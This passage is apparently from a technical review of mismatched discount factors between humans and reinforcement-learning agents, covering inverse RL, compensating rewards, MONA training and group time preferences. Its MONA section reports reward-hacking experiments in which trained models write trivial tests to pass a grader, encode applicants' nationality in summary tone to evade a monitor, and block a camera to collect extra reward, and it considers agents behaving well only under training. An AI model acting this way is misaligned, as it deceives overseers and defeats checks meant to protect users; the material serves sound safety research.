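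The "big-small" task is a grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and 20 in another, and each step has a penalty of 2. Impatient experts go to the nearer reward and patient ones go to the larger one. In the "cliff" task, experts can reach a reward of 20 by walking along an edge, with a penalty of 10 if they fall. Impatient experts keep away from the edge, while patient ones take the risk.

Yao and colleagues searched over discount factors in steps of 0.01. In the toy task with two experts, every pair of different discount factors fitted the experts' behaviour, and each pair gave a single reward function, up to a constant. They then used these rewards to plan in 100 versions of the task with randomly changed transition probabilities and discount factors. About 40% of the rewards transferred badly, losing on average more than half the value achievable with the true reward. In all three tasks,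 only the true discount factors fitted when there were three experts.

The search used the experts' exact action probabilities, which a real learner would have to estimate. Yao and colleagues also developed two practical algorithms, which recovered the order of the experts' discount factors but not their exact values. In the toy task, one algorithm estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 when the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. Using the reward it learned lost an average of 21% of the achievable value in new versions of the task.

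In the cliff task, the same algorithm estimated discount factors of 0, 0.31 and 0.55 instead of 0, 0.2 and 0.52, but the reward it learned caused almost no loss. In the big-small task, the average loss was about 4%. So a reward learned with the wrong discount factors can still be useful, although Theorem 4 does not guarantee this.

The method assumes that the experts have the same reward function. If the doctors in the ventilator example disagreed about how bad it is to have to put a patient back on one, the algorithms would attribute any difference in their decisions to patience, the only way they allow experts to differ. Yao and colleagues leave the case where experts differ in both reward function and discount factor to future work. Someone who wants an agent to learn their own preferences may also have no suitable group of experts to compare themselves with.

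### Finding the discount factor from known rewards

A learner that observes only one person can vary the task instead. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) assumes known rewards and an unknown discount factor. Given a person's complete policy, its algorithm finds every discount factor for which that policy is optimal.

These discount factors form one or more intervals between switching points. Smallwood showed in 1966 that the best policies on either side of a switching point differ in only one state, so the algorithm compares the person's policy only with those that change a single action. In a task with 100 states and 10 actions, there are 900 of these, whereas comparing all 10^100 policies would be impossible. For each of the 900, the algorithm solves a polynomial equation to find the discount factors at which the two policies are equally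 good, then checks whether the person's policy is the best of all policies at those points.

A single policy may be consistent with a wide interval of discount factors, so Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues observe the same decision-maker in a series of tasks with different rewards and transition probabilities. The true discount factor must lie in the interval for every task, so each new policy can narrow the interval. They simulated a decision-maker with γ = 0.9 in 20 successive versions of a task.

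| States | Actions | Estimated range for γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 to 0.90 |

The observer in these simulations did not choose the changes, and an observer who could choose them might need fewer. Suppose the owner of a renewable stock with harvests worth 5 keeps it when offered 50 but sells when offered 100. The owner's discount factor must then be between 0.909 and 0.952. The owner's response to an offer of 67 would cut this range in half, and each further offer could halve it again. Kirby's questionnaire uses the same principle with sums of money, but here the observer measures patience in the task the agent will take over.

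Even a narrow range for γ can leave a lot of uncertainty about the reward. In the first stock example, where the owner sold three times out of four, a learner given only that γ was between 0.87 and 0.91 would put the value of a harvest anywhere from 3.8 to 8.6.

The method is also sensitive to human error. In a four-state example, one policy is best only when γ is above 0.91, but its value is within 10% of the best possible at every γ above 0.09. If the observer allows for a person who falls up to 10% short of the best value, the observer learns almost nothing about the person's patience from seeing this policy. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also assume the observer sees what the person would do in every state, and leave partly observed policies to future work.

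Knowing the rewards is the hardest requirement to meet, since a learner that knew them would not need IRL. The learner could instead start with choices that involve no delay. If the owner prefers a harvest today to a payment of 4 today, but prefers a payment of 6 today to the harvest, then the harvest is worth between 4 and 6 to them at any discount factor. The learner could use such choices to find the rewards, vary the delays to find γ_H, and then use both to interpret the person's behaviour elsewhere. This works only if the person discounts in the same way there as in these choices.

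## Changing the agent's objective to correct the mismatch

A designer can correct a mismatch by changing the agent's discount factor, changing its reward, or deliberately making the agent short-sighted and having a person supply the foresight. All three can lead the agent to the human's best plan, but they require different knowledge and fail in different circumstances.

### Setting the agent's discount factor to the human's

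The simplest correction is to set γ_A equal to γ_H. If the agent then finds its best policy, that policy is also best for the human. The designer needs to estimate γ_H and convert it to a discount factor for each of the agent's steps. If a person has a discount factor of 0.97 per year and the agent acts once a day, γ_A should be 0.97^(1/365), or about 0.999917. Rounding this to 0.9999 shortens the effective horizon from about 12,000 days to 10,000, and rounding it to 0.999 cuts it to 1,000. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) similarly warns that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 adds more than 10% to the value of a constant stream of rewards.

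The conversion is harder if steps vary in length. When an agent runs errands online, one step might last a second and the next a week, while it waits for a delivery. No single γ per step suits both, so the designer has to discount each step by its actual duration.

The length of training runs also matters. Even an agent whose γ_A matches the owner's γ_H of 0.99 can make the wrong choice about the renewable stock that sells for 100 or yields 5 per step. If training runs last 20 steps and the agent treats the end of a run as the end of the task, it counts only 20 harvests. Their discounted value is 90, so the agent sells, although the full stream is worth 495 to the owner. The designer can prevent this by treating the cutoff as an interruption and crediting the agent with an estimate of the final state's remaining value.

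A high γ_A also makes learning harder. According to *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021), the amount of experience an agent needs grows with the square of the horizon or faster. Lengthening the horizon from 100 steps to the 12,000 in the example above could therefore require about 14,000 times as much experience. Even with a perfect model of the task, value iteration would need about 55,000 sweeps to reduce its error below 1% of its initial size, compared with 459 at γ = 0.99. A designer who lowered γ to make learning stable or to avoid overfitting would lose those benefits by raising it again.

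Some people also have no constant γ_H for the agent to copy. Hyperbolic discounters are one example, but Pitis shows that even time-consistent preferences may not fit a constant discount factor. He uses seven axioms of rational choice, including one that requires plans to stay consistent over time. These axioms allow the discount factor to depend on the state and the action, and even to exceed 1 in places, as long as the distant future eventually counts for little. He describes preferences over three paths along a cliff that satisfy the axioms, but no three-state task with a constant γ can reproduce them.

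### Paying the agent for the future it neglects

The designer can instead leave γ_A alone and change the reward. Let V_H(s′) be the best value the human could get from the next state s′, computed at γ_H, and let E stand for the average over the possible next states. The compensating reward is

r′ = r + (γ_H − γ_A) × E[V_H(s′)].

The agent weights the next state by γ_A, while the human would weight it by γ_H. The added term compensates for this difference through the agent's immediate reward.

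The proof that this works takes two lines. For every action in every state,

r′ + γ_A × E[V_H(s′)] = r + γ_H × E[V_H(s′)].

Maximizing the right-hand side over the available actions gives V_H(s), so V_H is also the agent's optimal value function under r′, and the same actions are optimal for the human and the agent.

In the hotel example, suppose an agent with Bob's discount factor of 1/3 manages Alice's share. Alice's discount factor is 2/3, so the hotel is worth $11 million to her before expansion and $18 million after it. The bonus is a third of whichever value the agent's action leads to. If an agent with Alice's discount factor works for Bob instead, it needs a charge rather than a bonus, because it gives the future more weight than Bob does.

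| $ million | Original reward | Reward for Alice's agent (γ_A = 1/3) | Reward for Bob's agent (γ_A = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone for a year | 3 | 6.67 | 1.5 |
| Expand | −1 | 5 | −4 |
| Each year after expanding | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| **Value to the agent of expanding now** | | 11 | 2 |
| **Value of waiting a year, then doing what is best** | | 10.33 | 4.5 |

Alice's agent now expands and Bob's doesn't, as each owner wants. The values in the last two rows are also exactly those that Alice and Bob would calculate for themselves.

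Pitis proves a more general version of this result. For any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have a best policy, and any constant γ in [0, 1), exactly one reward function reproduces the value of taking any action and then following the best policy. If the preferences come from a constant γ_H, that reward function is r′. A compensating reward therefore exists for these preferences even when no constant discount factor fits them. The result doesn't cover hyperbolic discounters, because their plans are not consistent over time.

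The reward that Turner and colleagues construct to match a policy at any discount factor is almost the same, but it depends only on the current state. The agent therefore gets the bonus for the best available action whichever action it takes, and chooses between actions only by the states they lead to. This works at any γ_A above 0, but an agent with γ_A = 0 ignores the next state and would be indifferent between all its actions.

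### What the compensating reward requires

Calculating V_H requires solving the task at the human's discount factor, which is what the human wanted the agent to do. Anyone who knows V_H can already find the best action in each state. The compensating reward is therefore most useful when the designer has only a rough idea of V_H or can't change the agent's discount factor.

To speed up learning, Cheng and colleagues deliberately lower the agent's discount factor and add the same bonus, using a rough guess, h, in place of the true value. Only the differences in h between states affect the agent's choices, because adding a constant to h in every state gives every action the same extra amount.

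Let ε be the largest error in h after the best such adjustment. If the agent is less patient than the human and finds its best policy under the altered reward, the formulas that Cheng and colleagues derive imply that the human's loss is at most

2ε × (γ_H − γ_A)/(1 − γ_H).

(They state a looser limit.) For γ_H = 0.99, the tighter limit is 8ε at γ_A = 0.95, 18ε at γ_A = 0.9 and 198ε at γ_A = 0. The result therefore depends more on the guess when the agent's horizon is shorter.

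A guess can be useful even if it comes from a poor policy. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, an agent walks along a row of ten states and should go right, but a low discount factor makes it go left. The agent still went left when they set h to the value of that short-sighted policy, but it went right when they set h to the value of moving at random. Moving at random earns even less than the short-sighted policy from the starting point, but its values rise and fall along the row in the same way as the true values.

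They also tested the method on simulated robots, estimating h from data that earlier policies had collected. It generally learned faster than the standard algorithm, though the gain was small on one task, and on another it may have settled on a worse policy. On a walking task, the best setting kept the agent's discount factor at about 95% of the original. Results were worse above 98%, so the shorter horizon itself seems to have helped. The method is designed to raise the agent's discount factor to the original as data accumulates, which removes the bonus and any error it carries from the guess. A designer could use the same schedule to correct a mismatch, starting with a compensating reward and ending with matched discount factors.

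### When the agent cannot follow the best plan

The compensating reward guarantees only that the best policy is the same. Pitis stresses that this reward may reverse the ranking of the other policies, and that real agents may never find the best one.

Suppose Alice could also sell her share of the hotel for $9.5 million. Expanding is worth $11 million to her and leaving the hotel alone is worth $9 million, so selling is her second choice. Her agent also values expanding at $11 million and selling at $9.5 million, but it values leaving the hotel alone forever at $6.67 million/(1 − 1/3) = $10 million, so it ranks her worst option second.

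The two rankings differ because the agent discounts later mistakes more than Alice does. Both agree that each year the agent fails to expand loses 11 − 10.33 = 0.67, valued in that year. Repeated forever, this loss adds up to 2 at Alice's discount factor but only 1 at the agent's. Selling causes a single immediate loss of 1.5 for both. An impatient agent with a compensating reward will therefore tolerate small, repeated mistakes that the human would accept a larger immediate loss to avoid.

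A compensating reward can become wrong if the task changes. Suppose the city bans expansion after the designer has calculated the bonuses. The agent knows about the ban, but its reward for leaving the hotel alone still includes a third of $11 million, although the hotel is now worth less than $11 million to Alice. The agent keeps the hotel, and Alice gets $9 million instead of the $9.5 million she would get from selling. An agent with Alice's discount factor and the original reward would sell as soon as it learned of the ban. The agent with the compensating reward would sell only after the designer recalculated V_H. It would then value leaving the hotel alone forever at $9.25 million.

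### Making the agent short-sighted on purpose

When γ_A = 0, the compensating reward becomes r + γ_H × E[V_H(s′)], and the agent takes the action that makes this immediate reward highest. The second term accounts for all later rewards. If a person supplies that term by judging how useful each action will be later, nobody has to specify γ_H or adjust it to the length of a time step, because the person's judgement already reflects how much they care about the future.

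Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model trained to imitate one. In practice, the agent acts over several steps as usual, and the designer then splits the record into single steps and trains on each one separately. A reward at step 2 never strengthens the action at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best policy, the agent's policy is optimal for the original task. This is the compensating reward at γ_A = 0.

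MONA addresses a different problem, reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. That cannot happen in a pure discount mismatch, where the reward function is correct. But the risk of reward hacking is a reason to prefer a short-sighted agent when the designer isn't sure of the reward function. Some hacks take several steps, and the early actions are useful only because of the rewards that later ones earn. An agent that gets no credit for later rewards has no incentive to take those early actions, even if the overseer could never have detected the hack.

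A low discount factor rules out such plans less firmly than MONA, which cuts off later rewards completely. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps 0.5% of its weight, so a reward of 1,000 still counts as about 5. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version of MONA that gives full weight to rewards within a fixed number of steps and none to later ones.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they built to encourage multi-step hacks. Two of the environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both methods received the same feedback.

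In the programming environment, the model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but did better on those tests.

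In the loan environment, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher without triggering the monitor, because its summaries described identical finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced its score. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

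The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect a second reward. Agents that planned only one step ahead, guided by approval, pushed in one box, while agents that planned over longer horizons learned to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

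These results show that MONA can prevent hacks of this kind, but not how common such hacks are, since the environments were designed to produce them, and the tests with language models had only two steps.

### The cost in performance

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than successful ordinary training, because the agent can learn only what the overseer can recognise as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. An overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's 37th move, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

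The method can still improve on its overseer. If the approval is the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the best action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. But since it evaluates only one step of its own at a time, it might never learn to take the first of two unfamiliar steps if it needed both to do better than the expert.

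Lengthening the agent's horizon usually recovers some performance, but not always. In one small task that Farquhar and colleagues describe, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Similarly, an agent whose discount factor is closer to the human's sometimes serves the human worse.

In 2025, MONA's creators did not recommend it for the systems of that time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. They intended it for later systems whose plans people cannot evaluate.

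### When the approval is wrong

An agent that depends on approval repeats the overseer's mistakes. Suppose the owner of the renewable stock has a discount factor of 0.99 but wrongly believes each harvest will be worth 0.9 instead of 5. The owner would value the harvests at 89 and approve of selling the stock for 100. An ordinary agent that kept the stock a few times would see the larger harvests and learn to keep it, but a MONA agent would not learn this because its training never links the later harvests to the decision to keep the stock.

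The overseer's impatience also affects what they approve. The person who planned a tiring job for day 30 would approve of keeping the booking if asked today, but would approve of cancelling it if asked on day 30. Using approval means the designer doesn't have to estimate the person's discount function, but the designer still has to decide when to ask.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent also has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. The shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings did this, and Liang and colleagues responded by collecting the ratings after the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues argue against doing so for future superhuman systems, because feedback based on outcomes makes multi-step reward hacking possible again.

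They have some evidence for this from the loan environment, where they replaced the overseer's prediction with a simulation. A fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and approval depended on whether that decision was right. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model picked up the hints. A designer therefore has to choose between relying on the predictions of an overseer, whom the agent can mislead, and using feedback based on outcomes, which the agent can exploit. For a short task with easily checked outcomes, such as buying a television, waiting for the outcome seems better. The argument for prediction is stronger if the agent could tamper with the outcome or its measurement.

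In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval from an imperfect source. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack, and used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval. The first two columns below come from the original researchers' released data, and the last shows his best run with learned approval.

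| Share of runs | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it rarely did the task either. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced an agent that did the task, or one that hacked. So far, the strong results in this environment depend on approval calculated from a policy that already solves the task, which is the same requirement that limits the compensating reward.

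### When short-sighted training does not produce a short-sighted agent

A trained agent may not behave according to the discount factor used in training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs. A model could similarly learn to pursue long-term plans from rewards for single steps. It might also have acquired such plans before MONA training began, or need to think far ahead to predict what an overseer will approve. Farquhar and colleagues cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of short-sighted training for this kind of reason. They say that MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that the agent won't attempt them.

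A single step can also contain a whole plan. In the programming environment, a model could cheat within its second step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and MONA would not prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable agent, that might mean short steps, since it could do a lot of damage in a long one.

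One of their experiments suggests that MONA can remove a habit as well as avoid creating one. They took a Camera Dropbox agent that always blocked the camera and retrained it with MONA. It stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in a single box, in about as many training steps as an agent trained from scratch. But this agent showed its bad habit during training, where low approval could discourage it. The overseer would have no bad behavior to discourage if an agent behaved well in training and acted on its own long-term plans only afterwards.

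## Compromise and exchange between two discount factors

So far we have judged plans by the human's discount factor, but sometimes there is reason to consider both discount factors. The agent may serve two people who differ in patience, or the more patient party may represent people who will live with the results later. Alice and Bob face this problem if one agent runs their hotel for both of them. Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, wants to expand now, while Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3, never wants to expand.

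### A joint plan for the hotel

Bahmani and colleagues judge a plan by its social welfare: the sum of its values to everyone the agent serves, using each person's own discount factor. If the owners wait k years and then expand, the total in millions of dollars is

13.5 + 2 × (2/3)^k − 2.5 × (1/3)^k.

The 13.5 is the total if they never expand. The other terms are Alice's gain and Bob's loss from expanding. Delay shrinks both, but Bob's loss shrinks faster.

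| Years before expanding | Value to Alice ($m) | Value to Bob ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Bob gains 1.67 from the first year of waiting, and Alice loses 0.67. He gains 0.56 from the second, and she loses 0.44. He would gain only 0.19 from a third, and she would lose 0.30, so the best joint plan is to wait exactly two years. An agent with a single discount factor would never choose this plan, because it would expand either immediately or never, whatever the factor.

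Adding up the values favours the more patient owner, because a steady $1 million a year counts as 3 for Alice and only 1.5 for Bob. If the agent first divides each value by the owner's effective horizon, so that a steady income counts equally for both, the best wait is three years. Someone has to decide which weights are fair, because they can't be derived from the task model. The method of Bahmani and colleagues works with any weights, since a designer can multiply each person's rewards by that person's weight.

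### Why the plan needs memory and commitment

Suppose the agent makes a new plan every January and treats that year as year zero. Each January the hotel is still unexpanded and the figures are the same, so the agent again decides to wait two years. It therefore never expands the hotel, and the total is 13.5 instead of 14.11.

Each January, the agent calculates that expanding at once is worth 13, while waiting is worth at least 13.5 whatever happens in later years. It therefore waits, even if it knows that it will always wait. To reach 14.11, it has to commit at the start to an expansion that it would reject if it restarted its calculation two years later.

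The agent also has to remember how long it has waited. Viewed from the start, a reward in year k is weighted (2/3)^k for Alice and (1/3)^k for Bob, so her weight relative to his doubles every year. In any year, one more year of delay reduces Alice's value by 0.67 and increases Bob's by 1.67, in that year's terms. The agent should therefore expand once her weight is more than 2.5 times his. The ratio is 1 at the start, 2 after one year and 4 after two, so the agent should expand after two years.

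An agent with no memory can do better than 13.5 only by choosing at random. If it expands with probability 1/4 each year, the expected total is 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues report this total but assign the probability of 1/4 to leaving the hotel alone, which would give 13.25.) The best such rule expands with probability of about 19% and gets 13.68.

### Joint plans in larger tasks

In any finite task, the joint plan eventually follows the most patient party's best plan, as in the hotel example. Bahmani and colleagues prove this for any number of parties, with the next most patient party's preferences settling any ties. A less patient party's weight shrinks faster, so after enough steps no benefit to that party can outweigh a loss to the most patient one.

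Their algorithm starts by finding this long-run plan. For every action in every state, it then calculates what each party would gain or lose from departing from the plan once. Delaying the departure by j steps multiplies each party's gain or loss by γ^j, where γ is that party's discount factor. The algorithm finds a step after which no departure raises the total, then works backwards from there to choose the earlier actions. The resulting plan is deterministic, and the agent only needs to remember how many steps have passed.

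With two parties, suppose that a departure gains the less patient one G and costs the more patient one L. It stops raising the total after

ln(G/L) / ln(γ₁/γ₂)

steps, where γ₁ is the higher discount factor. For the hotel this is ln(2.5)/ln(2) = 1.3, which rounds up to two years. With the same gain and loss but discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it would be about 90 steps.

People who differ only slightly in patience can therefore need a much longer joint plan than people who differ a lot. In one family of tasks that Bahmani and colleagues describe, departures can be worthwhile for 762 steps when the discount factors are about 0.5263 and 0.5238, and for 120,324 steps when they are about 0.50251 and 0.50249. If the ratios between discount factors are not too close to 1, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the task's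 size. In tests with up to 2,000 states and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states.

Ruling out memory makes the calculation harder. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether a memoryless plan can reach a given total is NP-hard, even for two parties with identical rewards. A fast method for it would therefore also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, and an option that gives each party a reward of -1, then a reward of 1 at every later step. Taking this option at step 2 lowers the total by 0.003, but taking it at step 3 raises the total by 0.006. A memoryless agent that might reach the same state at either time must make the same choice both times. Finding the best combination of such choices can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle with many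 interlocking conditions.

### Why no ordinary reward function gives the joint plan

With an ordinary reward function and one discount factor, some optimal plan always takes the same action in the same state. So for the hotel, either expanding at once or never expanding is at least as good as waiting two years. But the sum of Alice's and Bob's values is higher for waiting two years than for either of those plans, so no ordinary reward function with one discount factor can represent that sum.

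*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves the general result. The proof assumes that the parties and the aggregate all maximise expected utility and are consistent over time. It also assumes that the aggregate is indifferent between two prospects whenever every party is, that every party has some influence, and that the method works whatever the parties' preferences are.

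A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then makes the aggregate value a weighted sum of the parties' values, with a fixed weight w_i for each party i. Consistency over time requires the aggregate to have a single discount factor of its own, γ_Σ, for each step. But after one step, each party's term in the sum has shrunk by that party's own discount factor, so the two descriptions agree only if

w_i × γ_i = w_i × γ_Σ

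for every party. Since no weight is zero, all the discount factors must be equal.

Pitis illustrates the problem with one person who has two objectives. Each day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, while playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, the highest possible value. But a person who replans every morning will always choose to play that day and start work the next, so they play forever, which is worth 1.00.

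His solution is to change the weights over time, multiplying each party's weight by that party's discount factor after every step. The agent in the hotel used this rule to decide when to expand. The agent needs to store only one extra number per party, and if the designer includes these numbers in the state, an ordinary reward function works again.

The drawback is that the weights chosen on the first day govern every later decision. By year ten, Alice's weight is 1,024 times Bob's. If the owners then faced an unforeseen question, such as whether to close the restaurant, the agent would practically ignore Bob. His interests would count for less only because he was impatient ten years earlier, even though the hotel affects him no less than before.

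Pitis suggests softening this by either resetting the weights every N steps or moving them a little way back towards the parties' current weights at each step. In the hotel example, the first reset would have to come after the third annual decision, or the agent might postpone forever. Pitis tested gradual adjustment on a version of the work-and-play example in which the person slowly comes to value occasional play. Moving the weights 2% of the way back at each step gave the first day's planner 3.198 of a possible 3.200, and the person still eventually changed to the new routine. Replanning from scratch every day gave that planner only 2.635.

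### Unanimity, consistency and dictatorship

A group's choices can be inconsistent over time even if each member's choices are consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per day. They choose the reward with the higher sum of their discounted values. A reward of 10 today has a total value of 20, and a reward of 15 tomorrow has a total of 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

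The couple becomes more patient about distant choices because Constantine's share of the sum shrinks faster. In a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1+t). An agent that learned its time preferences from the pooled choices of many people could therefore look like a hyperbolic discounter even if none of those people discounted hyperbolically.

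Giving the agent the average of the discount factors makes it consistent, but it can reject plans that everyone prefers. For Alice and Bob, the average is 1/2. Suppose the agent could change each owner's income by +$17,000 this year, −$72,000 next year and +$72,000 the year after. In thousands of dollars, this change is worth 17 − 48 + 32 = 1 to Alice and 17 − 24 + 8 = 1 to Bob. At a discount factor of 1/2, it is worth 17 − 36 + 18 = −1, so the agent rejects a change that both owners want.

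Jackson and Yariv prove that no intermediate discount factor avoids this problem. They assume that all members discount exponentially and share one stream of consumption, and that the group ranks streams with a smooth utility function. The group must respect unanimity, preferring one stream to another whenever every member does. Its ranking of two streams must also stay the same when both are delayed by one step and given the same consumption in the new first step. Under these conditions, the group must use the discount factor of one of its members. If all the members' discount factors differ, that member's preferences alone determine the group's ranking.

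Majority voting doesn't help, because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. For example, three voters with discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1 might choose between a steady income and two proposals to change it. Proposal A changes the first three payments by +1, −6 and +6, and proposal B changes them by +2, −6 and +3. The first and third voters prefer A to the steady income, the first and second prefer B to A, and the second and third prefer the steady income to B. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles exist in any group of three or more people with the same utility function, unless at least half of them share a discount factor.

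Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion that a fair group must be inconsistent. They distinguish time consistency, which means that today's best plan stays best, from two other properties:

- **Stationarity:** on any given day, moving two options later by the same amount does not change which one the group prefers.
- **Time invariance:** the group applies the same ranking every day, counting delays from that day.

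Any two of the three properties imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines stationarity with time invariance, and a group that gives weight to members with different discount factors cannot be stationary. But the group can still be consistent, in the sense of following its plan, if it gives up time invariance. For a weighted sum of values, Millner and Heal show that this requires multiplying each member's weight by that member's own discount factor each period, which is the rule Pitis derived from his axioms. The theorem therefore allows the two-year plan and rules out only a planner that follows the plan and also resets the weights every year.

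Whether the clock should restart depends on who is affected. Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share. A planner that restarts its clock would now take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would think this unfair, which is a reason to keep the original weights when the same people are present throughout. Their other example is a country that discovers oil and must decide each generation how much to extract. The citizens alive at each date will probably weigh only their own opinions, so the clock restarts in practice. Millner and Heal predict this but do not claim that it is fair to later generations.

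Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for groups with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects became more patient when both payments moved later, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the study's definition. Millner and Heal reply that nobody in the experiment could revise an earlier choice. The results show that people who plan for a mixed group violate stationarity, but not that they would abandon their plans.

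### Serving the impatient party first

Alice and Bob can do much better than the joint plan if they can exchange money. Bob's share of the hotel is worth at most $4.5 million to him, but $11 million to Alice if she is free to expand. If she buys it for $5 million, Bob is better off than under his own favourite plan. Alice then has two shares worth $22 million together, or $17 million after paying Bob. Their combined value rises from $14.11 million to $22 million. This assumes that Alice has the cash and that an extra dollar is worth the same to both of them, however much they already have.

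Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, study such gains between two players in a repeated game. If the players have the same discount factor, mixing the outcomes of a single round can give them any average payoffs that repeating the game can. If their discount factors differ, both can gain when the less patient player gets the better outcomes early and the more patient player gets them later.

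Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested this with a two-player coordination game. In each round, one player gets 6 and the other gets 1 if they coordinate, and both get 0 if they don't. The table shows the average payoff per round from two plans for players with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9, with rounds weighted by each player's own discount factor.

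| Plan | Player at 0.3 | Player at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns, impatient player first | 4.85 | 3.37 |
| Impatient player gets 6 for two rounds, patient player gets 6 from then on | 5.55 | 5.05 |

Both players prefer the trade. With equal discount factors, the two averages would add up to 7 under any plan that always coordinates, so one player could gain only at the other's expense.

The researchers created the discount factors by giving each player a fixed chance of staying in the game after every round, and let the players chat before each game. With discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9, pairs made a trade of this kind in 93% of games, and the impatient player usually got the first three rounds. When both players were at 0.9, none traded and 91% took turns. Coordination failed less often in pairs at 0.3 and 0.4 than in pairs who were both at 0.3, because even that small difference made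 it obvious who should go first.

Trades are easy to sustain in this game because a player who refuses to cooperate gets 0 instead of 1. Lehrer and Pauzner show that in other games, many plans that would benefit both players cannot be sustained as an equilibrium, however patient the players are. One obstacle is that the impatient player collects its benefits first. When the other player's turn comes, an impatient player who considers only future rewards will refuse to cooperate if refusing gives it more than keeping the bargain.

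### A human and an agent as trading partners

Both the hotel sale and the coordination game give each party a separate payoff. In a pure discount mismatch, the human and the agent have the same reward function, so neither can give up a reward for the other to enjoy. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of the economic research, makes a similar distinction between private and common consumption. The human and the agent can still divide control, with the human's preferences determining the early steps and the agent's determining the later ones.

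To an impatient human, such a deal seems to give up little, since at γ_H = 0.9 everything after step 50 carries about 0.5% of the total weight. But when step 50 arrives, the human gives full weight to the present again and has a reason to take control back. An agent that foresees this has little reason to wait if it can secure control earlier. If other people will be living with the results by then, the human has traded away something that mattered mostly to those people.

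Bargaining also tends to favour the patient side. In the standard model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each refusal costs them one step of delay. The party that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1−γ₂)/(1−γ₁γ₂),

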